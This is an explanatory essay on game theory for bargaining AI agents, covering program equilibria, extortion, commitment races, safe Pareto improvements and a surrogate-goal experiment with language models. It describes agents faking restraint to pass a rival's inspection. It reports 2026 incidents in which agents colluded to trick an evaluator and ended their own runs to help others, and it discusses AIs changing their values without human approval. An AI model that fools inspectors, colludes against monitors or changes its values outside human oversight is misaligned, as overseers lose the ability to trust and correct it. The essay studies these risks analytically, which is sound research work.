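The two agents may differ greatly in skill. Suppose A almost never misses a faker, while B would miss A's faking 70 per cent of the time. Then A can profit from faking restraint, but B can't. If B is conditionally restrained and trusts its inspection, and A fakes, A's average payoff is 6.2 and B's is 1.3.

Faking works only if B overestimates how well it can inspect A. If B knows its miss rate, it can see that A would gain by faking, so it does better to threaten from the start. Both then get 2 points. Because B cannot read A, A gets 3 points less than it would under mutual restraint, and A's skill at reading B doesn't help.

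The stronger agent, A, therefore has good reason to make itself easier to inspect. It could give B a better inspection tool, but B would worry that A had designed the tool to overlook something. A formal proof about a short routine that controls A's means of harming B would be safer, because B could check the proof with a simple program of its own.

An agent A that is good at inspecting others may still be unable to prove its own restraint to another agent B, if nobody can prove anything useful about A's network and A won't let a simpler program take control. B then has no evidence to distinguish A from an agent that is faking restraint, however peaceful A is. A could still give up the means of doing harm, which B may be able to verify without understanding A.

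## When visible commitments make threats stronger

An agent that can prove it won't make threats can use the same tools to prove that it will. If a target reads the threatener's program and sees that it will carry out the threat whatever the consequences, the target can no longer hope that the threatener will back down. Attestation would even let the target confirm that the threatener is running that program.

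### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program games included a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for results that show how many different outcomes can be stable. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of average payoffs can come from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The players could produce these payoffs by some choice of actions, at random if necessary.
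- Each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

In the standoff game, each agent's minimax payoff is 2, which it can guarantee itself by always threatening. Mutual restraint therefore meets both conditions, but so do many outcomes that favor one agent.

For example, suppose both agents can read a shared random number between 0 and 1. Agent A submits a program that checks whether agent B has submitted one particular program, which Refrains towards A's program and Threatens any other program. If B has, A's program Threatens when the random number is below 0.7 and Refrains otherwise. If B has submitted anything else, A's program Threatens. When B submits the program A wants, A averages 7.1 and B averages 2.2. B can't do better by switching, because any other program would get it at most 2. A can't either,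 because B's program Threatens any program except the one A submitted. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium in the same sense as two restrained programs are.

If A raises the cut-off to 0.75, it averages 7.25 and B averages 2, which is all that B could guarantee itself by fighting. A cannot take more than that. (A could also use private random numbers and get the same averages, because B's program refrains whatever A draws. A shared number lets B confirm afterwards that A threatened only when the arrangement allowed it.)

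B accepts 2.2 because it can read A's program and see that A would threaten it every time it resisted, so better inspection doesn't help B here.

The folk theorem does not predict which of these outcomes will occur. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that even players who can make binding joint commitments may fail to agree on one, because each compares a proposal with what it expects to happen otherwise. In the game of chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will see the coin toss as an improvement. Each driver also has a reason to claim to expect this, even if they don't.

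### When the ability to simulate helps and when it hurts

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied a simpler case, in which only one player can read the other. That player can pay a fee to simulate its opponent, learn exactly what the opponent will do, and then choose the best response.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split equally. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI defects only 7 per cent of the time. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average,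 she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

Cheaper simulation makes the company more honest but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. If the fee fell to $1,000, the AI would defect only 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because at that rate the company gains nothing by defecting more.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can benefit both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated. In other games it can hurt either player or both. One of their examples is a small game with these payoffs, where the first number goes to the player who can simulate:

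| | Other player chooses Left | Other player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds with Down, so it gets 2 and the other player gets 1. With free simulation, the other player can commit to Right, knowing that the simulator will see this and respond with Up. The other player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1. The ability to read the other player halves the simulator's payoff because it makes the other player's commitment credible.

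The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose that in the standoff game, as in chicken, both agents get 0 if they both threaten. If one agent can simulate the other, the other can commit to Threaten. The simulator sees this and Refrains to avoid getting 0, so it gets 1 and the other agent gets 8. Kovařík and colleagues find that in games like chicken, paying a player to simulate removes the equilibrium that favours that player. It also removes one in which both players choose at random and do badly, so the simulator may gain or lose, depending on how the two would otherwise have played.

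Simulation can also create a temptation to cheat. In another of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, and one protects the profits with a four-letter password. The other won't try to guess it, because a wrong guess leads to jail. But if it could simulate the password's owner, it would learn the password and steal the money. The owner would foresee this and turn down the partnership, so neither would earn the 100.

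The model leaves out the kind of threat that matters most in program games. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses its best response, so it never accepts a loss to punish the other player. The harm in their examples therefore comes from the simulated player's power to commit and its loss of privacy. When both agents can read each other and commit to punishments, the folk theorem applies, and extortion like A's becomes possible in the standoff game too.

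Agents that can read each other may also cooperate at somebody else's expense, which is why Duclaux and colleagues warn about transparency between agents that debate or monitor one another. When each agent would gain by reporting the other, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. A developer who makes agents readable to each other so that they can avoid threats may therefore weaken supervision that depends on their distrust. Agents could limit this risk by revealing only the code that governs threats, though any shared code gives them something to coordinate on.

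### Two kinds of verified restraint

Suppose an agent proves that it will refrain whatever its counterpart does. If the counterpart is a DUPOC, which needs only a proof of restraint to refrain itself, both agents get 5. If the counterpart picks whichever option is better for itself, it threatens the agent, which gets 1. In the standoff game, such a counterpart would threaten even without the proof.

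The proof does cause the loss when both sides get 0 from mutual threats. A counterpart that thinks the agent will refrain with probability p gets 8p on average by threatening and 1 + 4p by refraining, so it threatens only if p is above 0.25. Proving that the agent is harmless raises p to 1, so a counterpart that was holding back because it thought the agent was dangerous now threatens. If the agent was peaceful all along, the proof has reduced its payoff from 5 to 1.

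Conditional restraint protects an agent from this, because the counterpart can also see what will happen if it threatens. But the protection comes from a clause that amounts to "refrain, or I will threaten you", which is nearly the same as a clause in A's extortionate program.

One difference is whether the penalty lowers the agent's own payoff. In the standoff game, answering a threat with a threat raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so it falls outside the definition of a threat as a policy of doing harm at a loss to oneself. If the 2s are replaced with 0s, the same response lowers the agent's payoff from 1 to 0 and meets the definition. The line of code is identical in both games, so a counterpart needs to know the payoffs as well as the program to tell whether the response is a threat.

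An inspector can learn more from what a program demands than from its penalty for refusal. A conditionally restrained program demands only the restraint it offers in return, and a counterpart that complies gets 5. A's program demands restraint while threatening 70 per cent of the time, and a counterpart that complies gets 2.2. An inspector that looked only for penalty clauses would reject both programs. One that also calculated the counterpart's payoff from complying could accept the first and reject the second.

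That test is easy to apply here because the two agents have the same options and payoffs. It is harder in the dispute over electricity, where one firm may need the block more, or may have had it last year. If that firm's agent is programmed to jam the rival's network unless the firm gets 60 per cent, the owner may sincerely regard this as defending its fair share, but the rival will see it as extortion. Inspecting the program reveals the demand for 60 per cent but can't settle what share would be fair.

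### Refusing to trade as a milder penalty

An agent could avoid the problem by refusing to deal with threatening counterparts instead of harming them. We can test how well this works by adding a third action, Withdraw, to the standoff game. If either agent chooses it, all dealings end and both get 3, an illustrative figure. A restrained agent now plays Refrain if its counterpart passes inspection and Withdraw otherwise.

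A threatener that fails inspection gets 3 instead of 5, which is enough to deter it. The most that one agent can extort also falls, because each agent can guarantee itself 3 by withdrawing. The most lopsided equilibrium now gives 6.5 to one agent and 3 to the other, compared with 7.25 and 2 before.

The milder penalty also removes an incentive to cheat during inspection. When the penalty is to Threaten, an agent gains from wrongly rejecting an honest counterpart, because it gets 8. If both agents instead withdraw from counterparts they reject, and each wrongly rejects the other with probability 0.1, each averages 4.62. An agent that deliberately raises its own probability of wrongly rejecting the other to 0.5 lowers its average to 3.9, so it does better by inspecting honestly.

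The drawback is that inspection has to be more accurate. An agent that fakes restraint gets 8 if it passes inspection and 3 if it fails. With the same false alarm rate, faking is worthwhile once inspection misses more than about 32 per cent of fakers, compared with 48 per cent when the penalty is to Threaten.

All this depends on withdrawal protecting the agent from the rival. A rival that can jam the agent's network can still do so after the agent has left the negotiations, and may take the electricity anyway. Refusing to trade can therefore replace retaliation only if the agent can also block the harm, for instance by cutting off the rival's access to its network.

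A refusal to deal can also be severe. If one firm is the only supplier of cooling water to another's cluster, the supplier's agent can demand almost anything in exchange for keeping the water running. The firm that needs the water is in much the same position whether or not this counts as a threat. A policy of withdrawing only from counterparts that make threats is harder to abuse than one of withdrawing from any counterpart that refuses a price.

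### The race to commit first

Visible commitments benefit whoever makes them first. Suppose that, in the version of the standoff game where mutual threats give both agents 0, each agent can lock itself into Threatening before it sees what the other has done. If only one agent locks itself in, the other sees this and Refrains, so the first gets 8 and the second gets 1. They get 5 each if neither locks itself in, and 0 each if both do.

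Suppose the counterpart locks itself in with probability x. An agent that does the same averages 8(1 − x), while an agent that waits averages 5(1 − x) + x. Locking in is better whenever x is below 0.75, so an agent that thinks its counterpart has a 50 per cent chance of locking itself in should rush to do the same. When both agents reason this way and neither has an advantage, the equilibrium is for each to lock itself in with probability 0.75. They then clash about 56 per cent of the time and average 2 each, compared with 5 each if both had waited.

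The clash happens because commitments take time to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that AIs would avoid it by each demanding, say, 60 per cent of a resource unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. An AI that visibly backs down when demands clash gives its counterpart a reason to make a high demand, so each may prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

Faster verification would shorten the period in which both agents could commit without seeing the other's commitment, but it would also make committing first more valuable, because the slower agent would see the commitment in time to give way. Agents might then spend less time thinking before they commit. They could remove the advantage of speed by agreeing to submit their programs at the same moment, with neither bound until both have read the other's. They would still have to agree on what the programs should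 do.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers instead accept that agents may go on making threats and try to reduce the damage when those threats fail. One way to do this is through a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses a formal definition of a safe Pareto improvement in which the agents replace one game with another. Given some assumptions about how players choose, each outcome of the old game corresponds to one or more outcomes of the new game. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if the corresponding outcomes are always at least as good for everyone as the old ones, and strictly better in at least one case.

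Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on the game of chicken. Two players can each Dare or Swerve. The second can also Concede, but never would, because Swerve is always better for it. Before playing, they agree to write "Dare" or "Swerve" on paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They also commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

| What the players write | Payoffs if they simply played this | Payoffs under the agreement | How they produce them |
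|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both Dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both Swerve |
| First Dares, second Swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second Concedes (8, 0), first pays it 3 |
| First Swerves, second Dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second Concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second Concedes, first pays it 4 |

Neither player does worse in any row, and in a clash each loses 2 instead of 9. They can also accept the agreement without deciding who would have won, so a player who expected the other to swerve can still expect that.

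Reducing only the loss from a clash would make the players more aggressive. In the original game, a player does better to Dare only if it thinks the chance that the other will Dare is below one in six. If players lost 2 in a clash instead of 9 and nothing else changed, the limit would rise to two in five, and clashes would become more common. Under the agreement, the limit stays at one in six because every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players' incentives are unchanged, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will choose as before.

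They also show that such agreements are possible in many more games if players can make payments that depend on what they write. If outside parties can also take part, for instance through a contract resembling insurance, an improvement exists in almost every game where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. All of these agreements need commitments that each player can trust. Otherwise, an agent could write "Dare", refuse to pay, and get 8 while the one that conceded got nothing.

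A second method is renegotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, describes programs that bargain as they otherwise would but, if their demands are incompatible, move to an outcome both prefer to the conflict that would follow. A program does this only if its counterpart's program will do the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without using the device. This is still a bad result, but better than the device being set off. In a milder version, the two agents accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

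### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent's principal values. Thwarting it does the principal no harm. In the dispute between clusters, one agent might come to object as much to its rival shutting down part of the rival's own cluster as to the rival jamming its network. The rival can then threaten to shut down its own machines. If the agent gives in, the rival gets the same concession that a threat to jam the network would have won. If the agent refuses and the rival goes ahead, the agent's principal loses nothing.

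*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compares a surrogate goal with a commitment never to give in. That commitment harms the threatener, so the threatener has a reason to resist it or to commit first. A surrogate goal doesn't change the threatener's chances. The owner also doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it tried to buy the threatener off.

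The threatener has to believe the surrogate goal is real, though. If the rival suspects that the agent doesn't really mind the shutdown, it will threaten to jam the network instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making up for some doubt by giving the threatener slightly better terms. For example, suppose a threat would cost the rival $90 to carry out against the surrogate goal and $100 against the network. The agent might take both threats equally seriously, which gives the rival a small reason to prefer the harmless one even if it isn't quite sure the agent minds the shutdown.

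So surrogate goals bring back the verification problem in another form. The target now has to prove to the threatener that it will give in to threats against the surrogate goal as often as to threats against its original goal. But it has a motive to announce a surrogate goal and then ignore every threat against it.

The approach also does not prevent a good deal of harm. A target that gives in still loses what the threatener demanded, and a threatener that carries out a surrogate threat still uses up resources doing so. Surrogate goals help most when the threatened harm is far worse than the concession.

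### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can be made to behave as though they had a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. Each scenario has three versions. In the first, someone makes an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In the second, the threatener threatens to burn $100 of their own money, and in the third, to do something pointless, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model decides whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it does.

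Their aim was for a model to give in to money-burning threats exactly as often as it had given in to the corresponding ordinary threats before they changed anything. They tried three main methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer money-burning threats as it answers ordinary ones.
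- **Three-step scaffolding.** Ordinary code calls the model three times, with a fresh context each time. The model first decides whether the text contains a money-burning threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. The model then responds to the rewritten text without knowing that anyone rewrote it.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method did almost as well, and prompting did much worse. One reason to separate the steps is that a model may be less inclined to give in if it knows the threat is harmless to the user.

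The three-step method had the smallest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, so the surrogate goal should change nothing. By their rough estimate, the three-step method shifted the probability of the model's choices by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting shifted it by a little over 5 points when the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 when it could not. Fine-tuned models shifted by about 9. Prompting also lowered some models' scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus's scores fell the most, mainly because it refused to answer more often. The other two methods had little or no effect on scores.

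Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, so their fine-tuning result comes from a model several generations old. The three-step method worked poorly on GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. In early trials, some unmodified models, even strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, and the researchers had to add instructions to stop this. The target could only give in or refuse. A target that could also retaliate or call the police would be harder to test, because it isn't clear what the matching response to a harmless threat would be.

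The experiment changes how a target responds to threats. It includes no threatening agent, so it can't show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat, or make more or fewer threats. It also doesn't test whether a counterpart could verify the surrogate goal.

The three-step method looks easier to verify than the others. A threatener that reads the scaffolding can see that the same model, with the same instructions, answers both kinds of threat. It then only has to check that the first two steps recognise and rewrite threats correctly, which it can test on its own examples without understanding why the model gives in or refuses. The threatener can't check a fine-tuned model this way, because the surrogate goal is somewhere in the weights.

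### Why agents might not adopt them

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Its current research agenda is mostly about what could go wrong.

The first difficulty is that making conflict less harmful may encourage higher demands, much as insurance may encourage carelessness. A counterpart that foresees this may refuse to take part. The Center considers two conditions that might reassure it. Under the first, participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part. The agent can still raise its demands because it expects the counterpart to take part. For example, it might demand 60 per cent of a resource in either case, but only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. The second, foreknowledge independence, rules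 this out, but the Center has not settled whether agents need to meet it.

Checking either condition is harder than checking restraint, because an inspector has to establish what the agent would have demanded in a situation that didn't arise. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents can verify precisely how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, which is a reasonable assumption for short programs. For neural networks, a counterpart could test participation independence by running the agent with and without its own participation and comparing the demands, but only if the agent can't tell that the comparison is a test. The Center is looking into whether an owner could avoid the problem by giving its AI a surrogate goal and then letting the AI do all the bargaining. The counterpart would then only need to verify the change of goal, but no current method does that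 reliably for a large network.

Agents may also disagree about which improvement to use, since different ones favour different parties, and this recreates the bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would lose no more than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. Their proof assumes that agents commit at the same time and don't expect counterparts that opt out to bargain harder against agents that take part. The Center has not yet established how far the result depends on these assumptions.

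The other worry is that a surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making other commitments about how to bargain. An agent that sets its demands first and adopts the surrogate goal later will have set those demands knowing that threats would target something its owner doesn't care about. Early AI systems or their developers could therefore accidentally rule out surrogate goals through a hasty commitment or a rule meant for another purpose. The Center gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

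The agenda includes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and making the case to AI companies for keeping the option open where doing so takes little effort. The Center also wants AI systems to help with the research, but has so far found them mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background.
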